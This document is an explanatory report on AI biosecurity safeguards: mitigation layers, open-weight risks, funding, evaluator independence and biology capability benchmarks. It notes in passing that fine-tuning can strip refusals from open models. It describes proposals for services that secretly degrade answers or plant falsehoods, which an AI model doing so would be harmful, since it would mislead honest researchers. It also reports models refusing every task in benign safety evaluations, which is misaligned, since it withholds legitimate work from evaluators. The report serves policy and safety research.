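# Research on biosecurity safeguards for AI models and its results so far

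## How AI could aid biological misuse and where safeguards act

Biosecurity safeguards for AI models are meant to stop people from using AI to make, obtain or release a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease) or a toxin (a poison made by a living thing). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word "biosecurity" in connection with deliberate or unauthorised acts. Accidents in legitimate laboratories fall under a related field, biosafety.

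In 2025 several large AI developers released new models with extra protections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. No attack of this kind has happened, which Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives as one reason well-informed people still disagree about the size of the danger.

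### Language models, biological models and agents

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from enormous amounts of text and answers in text. In biology, it can explain a paper, draft an experimental plan or suggest why an experiment failed. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. After the first, general round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data to shape how it replies.

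A biological AI model learns from protein or DNA sequences and produces predictions or designs rather than conversation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, and can generate new DNA sequences. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. Those viruses do not infect people.

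An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work with tools such as software, databases or laboratory equipment. A language model typically plans the work and uses a specialist biological model when the work needs a design. CRISPR-GPT, an agent for gene editing, planned experiments that junior researchers then completed successfully. Agents complicate safety because they let people use specialist tools through a chat window, and because the combined system can do more than the language model alone, sometimes including tasks the model alone would refuse. It is still unclear how much easier this makes the tools to use for someone without training, since few researchers have measured it. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from Homeland Security News Wire, finds no public evidence that an agent has ever started a weapons project on its own initiative.

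### The stages between intent and harm

Deliberately causing an outbreak takes many steps. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides them into planning stages and physical stages. Dividing them slightly further, into information, design, materials, laboratory work and release, makes it easier to see where AI might help.

The most obvious way AI could aid misuse is by providing information. Much of the relevant science is already public, but it is scattered and written for specialists. A language model can gather it, explain it and fit it to the reader's situation faster than a search engine can. Biological AI models could help with design, which is necessary only if someone wants to alter a pathogen or toxin or invent one. CSET points out that AI-enabled designs are digital predictions, harmless until someone produces them in the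 real world.

Materials are harder for software to supply, but AI might help a person get past the controls on them. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, treats this as a separate risk in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). She calls it circumvention and lists it alongside novelty (designs not found in nature) and uplift. Uplift, the term used most often in this research, means how much AI help improves what a person can do, compared with using other resources such as the internet.

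Laboratory work has long been the main obstacle to biological misuse. Experiments fail for reasons that no textbook lists, and people mostly learn at the bench how to work out what went wrong and what to change next, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge. Language models can now supply some of it by answering troubleshooting questions, and AI agents can run some laboratory robots. The last step, release, is also physical, and disease surveillance and outbreak response can help more there than any control on a model.

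Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that hands-on work remains a substantial barrier. That interpretation seems fair, but the randomised laboratory trial behind it tested models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Why the same answer can serve a vaccine or a weapon

Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve legitimate research but could also be used to cause harm, which is common in biology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models (biological AI models trained on protein sequences) to predict which mutations would let the virus escape people's immunity. Vaccine developers need that forecast, but it would also help someone who wanted a virus that vaccines do not stop. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, described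 the overlap to The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) as close to complete, since the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind its antidote.

In chemistry, a model built for drug discovery has to estimate toxicity so that chemists can avoid it. Researchers repurposed one such model within hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some already known and some new. They did not need to add a capability, because the model could already estimate toxicity.

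Whether a request is harmful depends on the purpose of the person asking, which the request seldom reveals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. Both a civil servant revising the plan and an attacker would ask that. A safeguard that refuses both of them is over-refusing, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal is a drawback of nearly every measure in this field. A developer could eliminate misuse by having its model refuse to discuss biology at all, but the model would then refuse every harmless biology question too.

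### The novice and the expert

Biological attacks are rare partly because few people have both the motive and the skill to carry one out. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. AI might increase the number who have both, either by helping motivated people gain the skill or by giving skilled people a motive.

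One case is a novice with a motive but little training who seeks a known pathogen, one found in nature or described in the literature. The novice needs explanations, materials and a lot of troubleshooting, and would most naturally turn to a language model for help. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* analyses a similar case, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and cautions that this is one narrow pathway among several.

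The other case is an expert who wants to create a new or modified pathogen. This person has the training and probably the laboratory, and gains little from an explanation of textbook virology. AI, particularly biological AI models, could speed up the work and produce designs that unaided experts would not find. But AI still has far to go. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments then confirmed that it worked. A novel sequence is also not necessarily harmful. Chan and colleagues distinguish between achievements that headlines often conflate: predicting what a protein does, improving an existing sequence, writing a genome, building a living organism from it, and producing one that is dangerous.

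To test how much AI could help novices, researchers score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They also run trials in which untrained volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without AI. These methods show little about how much AI could help experts, so tests for that case examine what biological models can predict or design and how well those outputs hold up in a laboratory.

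The most useful safeguard also depends on who is seeking help. Refusing to answer a question most hinders someone who depends on the answer. A trained virologist's questions look like ordinary virology work, so knowing who is asking helps more. RAND (2026) makes a similar distinction based on resources, suggesting that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a well-funded group may respond only to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

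Real people fall between these two types. Someone who has taken a university biology course may gain more from a chatbot than a beginner, because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. An insider at a legitimate laboratory has already passed the identity checks. Whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly enables novices is disputed, and developers have so far justified their precautions mainly by citing the risk from novices. Several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards.

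### Five places to put a safeguard

The most convenient overview of the defences is the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers. It sorts measures by function, and each function corresponds to a place where the measure acts. It covers only severe, large-scale misuse and does not identify which combination of measures works best. The last two columns describe the situation in July 2025.

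| Where it acts | Function in the taxonomy | Examples | Language models | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Capability limitation | Data filtering, unlearning | Common | Increasingly common, mostly as filtering |
| Model behaviour | Behavioural alignment | Training to refuse | Common | Theory only |
| The service around the model | Detection and intervention | Classifiers, account monitoring | Common | Theory only |
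| User access | Access control | Staged release, identity checks | Widely used | Widely used |
| Outside the model | Support for the wider ecosystem | Synthesis screening, sharing of warnings | Independent of the model | Independent of the model |

Data filtering removes selected material from a model's training data so that the model does not learn the related capability. Unlearning tries to remove the capability after training, but modest effort may reverse it. Filtering is more thorough, but developers have to decide which virology to cut, and a model can still develop a worrying ability by combining harmless material.

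Refusal training changes a model's responses but leaves its hazardous knowledge in place. Developers train the model on examples of hazardous requests paired with polite refusals, or reward answers that human raters prefer. This suits conversational models. A protein model receives only a sequence or a structure, with no stated request to refuse, which partly explains why the table lists "Theory only" for biological models in this row. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's draft *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024) recorded "No coordinated effort" under several of its headings for biological design tools. A year later there had been progress on filtering, but the Forum still knew of no refusals or monitoring in use on such models.

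Developers can also add safeguards to the service around a language model. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks hazardous ones. Account monitoring looks for patterns over weeks that no single message would reveal. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to try other approaches that are harder to detect, so it may sometimes be better to monitor than to block. The Forum also lists two experimental measures. A service could quietly slow down or degrade its answers to a suspicious user, or a developer could train a model on plausible falsehoods about dangerous procedures. Both would mislead honest researchers whenever the system misjudged them.

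Access controls limit who can use a model. Under managed access, only verified users can use a sensitive model, tool or dataset, with stricter checks for higher risk. In 2025 the Forum still listed identity checks for particular capabilities as experimental. But The Irish Times reported that by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

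Safeguards outside the model work regardless of which AI system a person used, or whether they used one. The main one is synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA manufacturers check the order and the customer before turning a digital design into a physical molecule.

The Forum's case for using several layers depends on the layers failing independently. For illustration, if each of three layers misses one harmful attempt in ten and the misses are unrelated, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same disguise works on every layer, one in ten still gets through. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may therefore provide much less protection than a classifier and a DNA order check, whose weaknesses have little in common.

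### What open weights take away

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps it on its own computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Openness has large benefits for research, and most biological AI tools are open. But *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, observes that nobody can contain the weights once they are released.

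Several of the safeguards in the table stop working once a model can be downloaded. The developer's classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's own service, which a downloaded copy doesn't use. The developer also cannot check the identity of people using the copy, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Chan and colleagues therefore call the remaining safeguards unenforceable, and add that developers often choose openness by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

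Anyone who obtains a model's weights also gets the safeguards the developer built into them. Fine-tuning can remove refusals. Filtering the training data lasts better because the model never learned the material, though further training can restore some of it. The relevant measure is tamper resistance, which is how difficult it is for someone with the weights to undo a safeguard.

The gap in safeguards is widest among biological models, many of which need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Another examined 57 leading tools, judged 23% of them (about 13) to have high misuse potential, and found 61.5% of that group (about eight) fully open. Even this small number matters because nobody can recall a fully open tool after its release.

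Keeping one model closed doesn't prevent people from misusing others. The Frontier Model Forum expects more developers to reach a given level of capability as training gets cheaper, and some may release their models without safeguards. A person refused by one model could then turn to another, and preventing misuse would depend on checks outside the models.

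## Who does the research and who pays for it

AI developers control most of the safeguards on their own models but do only part of the research behind them. Nonprofits write many of the tests, policy institutes propose rules, government institutes run their own tests, and university and open-source groups experiment on models that anyone can inspect. The field is small, and its members often work for or with one another. For example, SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, licenses tests to AI companies, has won contracts from public bodies in the United States and the European Union, and publishes with RAND.

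### Tests and lists of dangerous topics

SecureBio, a nonprofit, has an AI team that measures what AI models can do in biology and a separate programme that searches genetic sequence data for signs of new pathogens. The AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI*, a review of the year by the nonprofit's executive director and its director of AI (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). The team's best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical virology questions, and the team keeps several other benchmarks private. Red Queen Bio is another outside evaluator that AI companies use, according to the Irish Times. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also builds benchmarks that cover virology.

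Biologists write the questions for SecureBio's tests, and human experts answer them for comparison. An AI company licenses a test, runs it on a new model and publishes the score in the model card, a document that describes the model and its risks. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's work in model cards or risk frameworks. A high score may lead a company to add safeguards, but the test itself does not change the model.

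SecureBio also supplies training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers use to change the model itself. Developers filter data using the lists, so SecureBio's choices affect everyone who later uses the model. According to Mueller and Donoughe, this material went directly into the design of several frontier models (the most capable of their time) and reduces their capacity for catastrophic misuse while preserving their beneficial abilities. But they name no models and give no figures, so outsiders can't check how closely each developer followed the list or how much useful biology the model lost. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of the most dangerous topics could help an attacker choose one.

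SecureBio writes both the tests and the lists, so if its staff overlook a dangerous topic, developers will leave it in the training data and the tests may not reveal the mistake.

### Strategies and policy advice

RAND, a large American research institute, has a team of biosecurity specialists, AI engineers and policy analysts. The team's head, Steph Guerra, came from NIST, the US standards agency, where she built up the government's ability to test AI models for national security risks. Her team's strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. She told RAND's podcast that the strategy combines nine layers of defence.

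NTI | bio, the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, focuses on international agreement. Its AIxBio Global Forum ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the overlap between AI and biology) first met in 2024. The members listed on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page include people from Google DeepMind, RAND and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and researchers from India, Jordan, Singapore and China. The forum has two working groups, one on biological design tools and one on forecasting, risk assessment and evaluation. It cannot make rules, so it relies on governments and companies to adopt its recommendations. NTI has also written a framework for managed access to biological AI models.

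NTI also publishes regular surveys of the field. For the spring 2026 *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) interviewed experts, several of whom thought researchers had concentrated on producing test results without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Without that decision, policymakers have no agreed way to act on a worrying score. An evaluation nonprofit can't make this decision alone, because it involves weighing the benefits of biology research against a small chance of a very large disaster on behalf of everyone else.

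In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised the government to begin with voluntary guidelines for developers of biological AI tools, because it judged that nobody yet understood the risks, or the options for reducing them, well enough to write regulation of the right scope. One of its advisers gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee alongside the head of IBBIS, an international organisation that works on DNA synthesis screening. In the United States, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes that regulation should at least cover AI that could help create pathogens able to start pandemics, or the equivalent in animals or plants. It acknowledges other biological harms from AI but wants governments to address the risk of such outbreaks first.

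### Safeguards inside companies

Company teams turn this research into working safeguards, such as filtered training data and account monitoring. They can also study training data, user conversations and unreleased models, which outsiders rarely see. The company decides how much of the teams' findings to publish.

Several developers are also putting money and staff into biological defence. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which works on drug discovery, have started what they call a bioresilience programme. It addresses misuse of Google DeepMind's own models and helps governments and scientists use AI against outbreaks. Google DeepMind counts more than 15 partnerships of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Better defences would help against outbreaks from any source, but they don't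 make a model harder to misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum lets companies compare methods that they might otherwise keep to themselves. It also distributes research grants.

### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office all help evaluate advanced models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, describes the British institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates them. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that in October 2026 the UK government gave the institute another £120 million for testing and research. The institute also works on other risks, so only part of this money will go to biology.

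CAISI, part of NIST, awarded SecureBio a contract for biology research and development. SecureBio also has a share in a contract to deliver biological evaluations to the EU AI Office. Mueller and Donoughe see these contracts as steps towards making evaluation a normal part of government oversight. The contracts also mean that some official testing draws on the same small group of specialists as the companies' testing, so a government result that matches a company's may be weaker confirmation than it looks.

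### Experiments in the open

University researchers mainly contribute studies that others can examine and repeat. Researchers from Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley worked with SecureBio and the data company Scale AI to study whether language models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open language models, has worked with Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute on data filtering. It releases the filtered models, so other researchers can download them and try to restore what the filter removed.

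Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia are preparing to test whether benchmark scores predict what a person can do with a model. Their $3.4 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation, announced in the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), also covers attempts to remove risky knowledge from a model without damaging its useful abilities. Private grants like this matter more when public funding is short, and Teran reports that cuts to US academic research funding have left some laboratories able to continue existing work but unable to start anything new.

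### Where the money comes from

The most prominent private funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years, made in November 2024, and lists three others worth about $5.4 million in total. About $4 million of that was for detecting pathogens, so a funder's total for SecureBio is a poor measure of how much it spends on AI. SecureBio has since secured another multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

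Funding for "biosecurity" in general also covers work other than AI safeguards. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, which closed in May 2026, invited ideas on clean air and protective equipment as well as on safeguards for AI and biotechnology.

AI companies pay for some outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners and more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that together received more than $5 million. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Faculty AI, a British company, received money to automate red-teaming (probing a model for ways to make it misbehave) for biological risks. The California Institute of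 Technology is working on detecting dangerous proteins that imitate known ones. Several of the other projects concern cybersecurity or AI agents in general. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, which removed a layer of separation between the companies and the researchers they fund.

| Who pays | Who receives it | Amount | Purpose |
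|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | SecureBio | $4m over three years | General support |
| AI companies and philanthropies, through the AI Safety Fund | 11 research groups | Over $5m | AI safety, including biosecurity |
| Hewlett Foundation | University of Virginia | $3.4m | Benchmark scores compared with what people can do |
| UK government | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Detection and medical countermeasures at first |
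| OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200m, not in cash | Credits, model access and technical support |
| UK government | Wider biosecurity initiative | £65m | Surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| UK government | AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing and research on all kinds of AI risk |

The cost of this research varies widely. Open Philanthropy spent $18,550 on a public dashboard that tracks models' scores on biology tests. The University of Virginia grant is more than 180 times as large, mainly because laboratory studies with human participants need more people and equipment. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Funders with small budgets will therefore tend to pay for benchmark scores, even though laboratory studies are more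 informative.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will operate as an independent nonprofit. The government will provide £100 million (about $134 million), according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab is part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative that also involves the UK's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* gives the initiative's total funding as £165 million, which matches the lab's £100 million plus £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures.

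OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. Credits let the lab's scientists use the companies' models without paying, but they can't cover salaries or laboratory equipment. They probably also cost the companies less than their face value, so adding them to the public money to get £300 million exaggerates the lab's budget.

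Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models, a weaker commitment than the other two companies made. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the lab access to its biological AI models.

The lab will first work on detecting emerging threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office includes prevention and AI-enabled risks in the lab's broad mission, and Hindustan Times describes preventing AI from helping someone build a biological weapon as one of the lab's two main objectives. But the lab's initial tasks do not include model testing or model safeguards, which remain mostly with the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office did not name a director, site or opening date when it announced the lab, and has yet to give details of the scientific advisory committee, so the lab's priorities may still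 change.

### Whether evaluators can be independent

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access to models, and some also depend on them for income. SecureBio licenses its tests to several developers, assesses their models before release and receives grants from the Frontier Model Forum. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could hire a different one next time, so an evaluator might soften a report to protect the relationship, even without being threatened.

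The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board, has also funded SecureBio's detection programme. SecureBio keeps separate leadership and budgets for its detection and AI work, and the AI team has published a conflict-of-interest policy. These measures make it harder for the funder to pressure the AI team directly, but SecureBio as a whole still benefits from the money.

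The argument for working with AI companies is that useful testing needs their cooperation. If the public version of a chatbot answers few hazardous questions, an evaluator can't tell from that alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. The evaluator also needs to test a version with the safeguards turned off, which a company can't responsibly give to everyone. Testing before release also gives the developer time to fix problems. SecureBio's topic lists, too, would have no effect unless developers used them.

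This is a good argument for companies giving evaluators access to their models, but a weaker one for companies paying them. Someone else could pay, most obviously philanthropies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thinks philanthropy has a natural role in creating guardrails for AI because government moves more slowly. He said of AI companies in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

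But a growing share of philanthropic money may come from AI companies' success. Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that funding for independent scrutiny would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related concern that donations from an AI company's employees could become the main income of the organisations meant to oversee it. Even if those donors don't interfere, grantees may avoid criticism that they expect a donor to dislike.

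Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. It will now donate any shares it receives to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, it will therefore keep no financial interest in the companies it funds, which should make its policy work more credible. The commitment doesn't cover donations it receives from people who became rich by working at AI companies.

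Public funding avoids much of this, though a government institute still needs access to the models. The EU has the strongest position, since Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and a company that refuses risks a fine. Staff also move between the companies and the organizations around them. Reid notes that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the UK lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Hindustan Times reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, an author of the study with Oxford and Berkeley, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026. Such moves spread scarce expertise, but they also give people in oversight roles a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might later hire them.

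There is little direct evidence on whether evaluators hold back criticism. SecureBio clearly did not in one case, when it said it was uncertain how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would withstand attempts to get around them. Teran found that comment in the system card, OpenAI's own published report on the model. This counts in favour of both organisations, but the public cannot tell whether companies have left out other criticisms.

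## Testing what models know and can do in biology

A capability test measures what an AI model can do, whether or not the model would normally agree to do it (refusal tests cover that separately). In biology, many older tests consist of multiple-choice questions about facts. Later ones cover practical laboratory problems, and the newest give an agent a computer and a task to complete. Models now outscore human experts on many of these tests, but it is hard to say what a high score means for the risk of misuse.

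### How researchers build a test

Test designers start with a harm they want to prevent and choose a skill that someone would need to cause it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends studying past attempts at bioterrorism and the abilities that new technology might bring, and picking tasks that match successive steps towards harm. The test itself shouldn't teach anything dangerous, so designers often test a related skill instead. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers laboratory methods that someone could misuse but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

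Once specialists have written the questions, human experts answer them to provide a baseline for judging whether a model's score of, say, 40% is poor or remarkable. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who could program and had a PhD or similar industry experience. They paid $200 per task, allowed up to five hours for each and banned AI help. The biologists spent 175 hours in total, about five per submission, so some may have run out of time.

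SecureBio often gives its experts only the questions in their own fields, while a model has to answer all of them. The experts probably score higher this way than they would on the whole test, so a model that still beats them has done well.

The next step, called elicitation, is to draw out the model's best performance. Testers give it suitable tools, time to reason and several attempts. They also have to stop refusals from hiding what the model knows. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested both the version that OpenAI planned to launch and a "railfree" version, which had no guardrails around it and no trained tendency to refuse.

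Without a version of the model that has no guardrails, testers can calculate the score on the answered questions alone, but this score can also be misleading. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests and did very well on the rest. If the questions they answered were the easier ones, scores calculated this way are too high.

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers and many software tasks quickly and consistently. A human expert or another AI model has to judge longer written answers. Designers of biosecurity tests often keep the questions private, because published questions may end up in the next model's training data.

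### From recalling facts to solving laboratory problems

The best-known test of recall is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote its questions, which cover hazardous biological knowledge. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers widely use WMDP-Bio both as a proxy for a model's capacity to help with misuse and as a check on whether unlearning has worked.

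Multiple-choice recall tests are easy to run, but they show little about whether a model can use what it knows. On a question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and a model that rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two is right half the time. Someone whose experiment is failing needs help working out what went wrong, with no list of answers to choose from.

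SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to this situation because its questions are about practical methods and troubleshooting. In the recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no incorrect ones.

Counting a question as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly makes scores look low. On a question with five true-or-false statements, someone who guesses has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of getting all five right. Someone who is right 80% of the time on each statement has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵), assuming that the mistakes are unrelated. With ten statements, that chance falls to about 11%.

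The current version of the test, released in July 2026, has 279 questions, of which 172 require images and 107 are text-only. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If every question had five statements, that score would correspond to judging about 73% of the statements correctly, so experts may know much more than a fifth of the material.

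Models outscored the experts some time ago. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, lists 35% for OpenAI's o1 (released in December 2024), 44% for o3 (April 2025) and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). SecureBio measured about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, gave the 107 text-only questions to its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. These results suggest that models anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, but they come from different versions or parts of the test, so they don't show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than GPT-5.6 Sol.

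Under the same five-statement assumption, the model's score of 56.4% corresponds to judging about 89% of statements correctly, compared with 73% for the experts. The model still leads, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

Reflection AI also ran three related SecureBio tests on the same 13 models. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens of biosecurity concern, and World-Class Biology has advanced research problems with written answers.

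| Test | Text-only questions | Expert reference score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

SecureBio says the expert scores in the last three rows are above the typical expert's result, so the models' lead over a typical expert is slightly larger than it looks.

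### Giving the model tools and a job

ABC-Bench (Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark) tests AI agents on doing tasks rather than answering questions about experiments. It has three tasks, each with up to ten variations. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes code for a robot that moves liquids between containers. The third concerns synthesis screening.

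Liu and colleagues tested eight models, ten times on each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, human experts averaged 0.33 on DNA design, 0.20 on the robot task and 0.22 on the screening task. The models' averages exclude refusals, which were common on the DNA tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on DNA design in every scored run, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the robot task. Models did worst on the screening task, which requires a method that nobody has published. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at inventing new ones.

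Later results fit that conclusion. When Reflection AI repeated two of the tasks, three open-weight models scored 100% on DNA design, while the best score on the screening task was 46.2%. Reflection AI used a panel of AI models to grade the screening task, so that score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues also ran the robot task in a real laboratory, where o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, wrote code for a robot to assemble harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A person told the model where each ingredient was and passed back any error messages. All three attempts worked, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was correct. The model did better than in the simulation, probably because there it often failed to check its own code. A test that gives an agent no human help can therefore underestimate what the agent would achieve with a little help.

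ABLE, another SecureBio benchmark, tests whether a language model can use specialist biological AI models such as AlphaFold3. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, divided a protein design project involving a human virus into one planning task and eight practical ones. They withheld the name of the virus and the property the agent had to change. Seven of the 15 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused every task, so the rankings leave out several of the most capable models of the time.

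Eleven experts attempted three of the nine tasks. They averaged 0.55 in planning, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.88. The experts also did worse at choosing the best designs from a set of predictions (0.70, against 0.90 and 0.92). But they did as well as Claude Sonnet 4, and better than Gemini 3 Pro, at running a design tool themselves.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight practical tasks. Cai and colleagues call this "workflow success", although the model did each task separately and was given the correct answers to earlier ones wherever it needed them. To estimate how often it would complete the whole project unaided, they suggest multiplying its success rates on the eight tasks. Four of those rates were 100%, and the others were 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%, which gives 2.7%, or about one attempt in 37. This estimate is rough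 because each rate comes from only ten runs.

RAND's study of agents, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), focuses on an earlier difficulty, knowing which tool to use. The researchers wrote 61 questions and put each one to seven models in two formats, one offering 53 tools to choose from and the other offering none. Of the questions, 32 described only a function, such as designing a protein, and 29 described a project that carried some risk.

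Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions when they had a list of answers to choose from, and most did nearly as well without it. On the project questions, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The project questions may have been harder, since Lee and colleagues wrote them separately rather than adding context to the plain ones. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a biology graduate with a search engine would have done as well.

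Lee and colleagues then had agents use two tools, one that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Agents that agreed to try usually took a sensible approach, and those that failed often did so because of a single data-handling mistake. Lee and colleagues think a careful person watching the agent could have caught many of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool.

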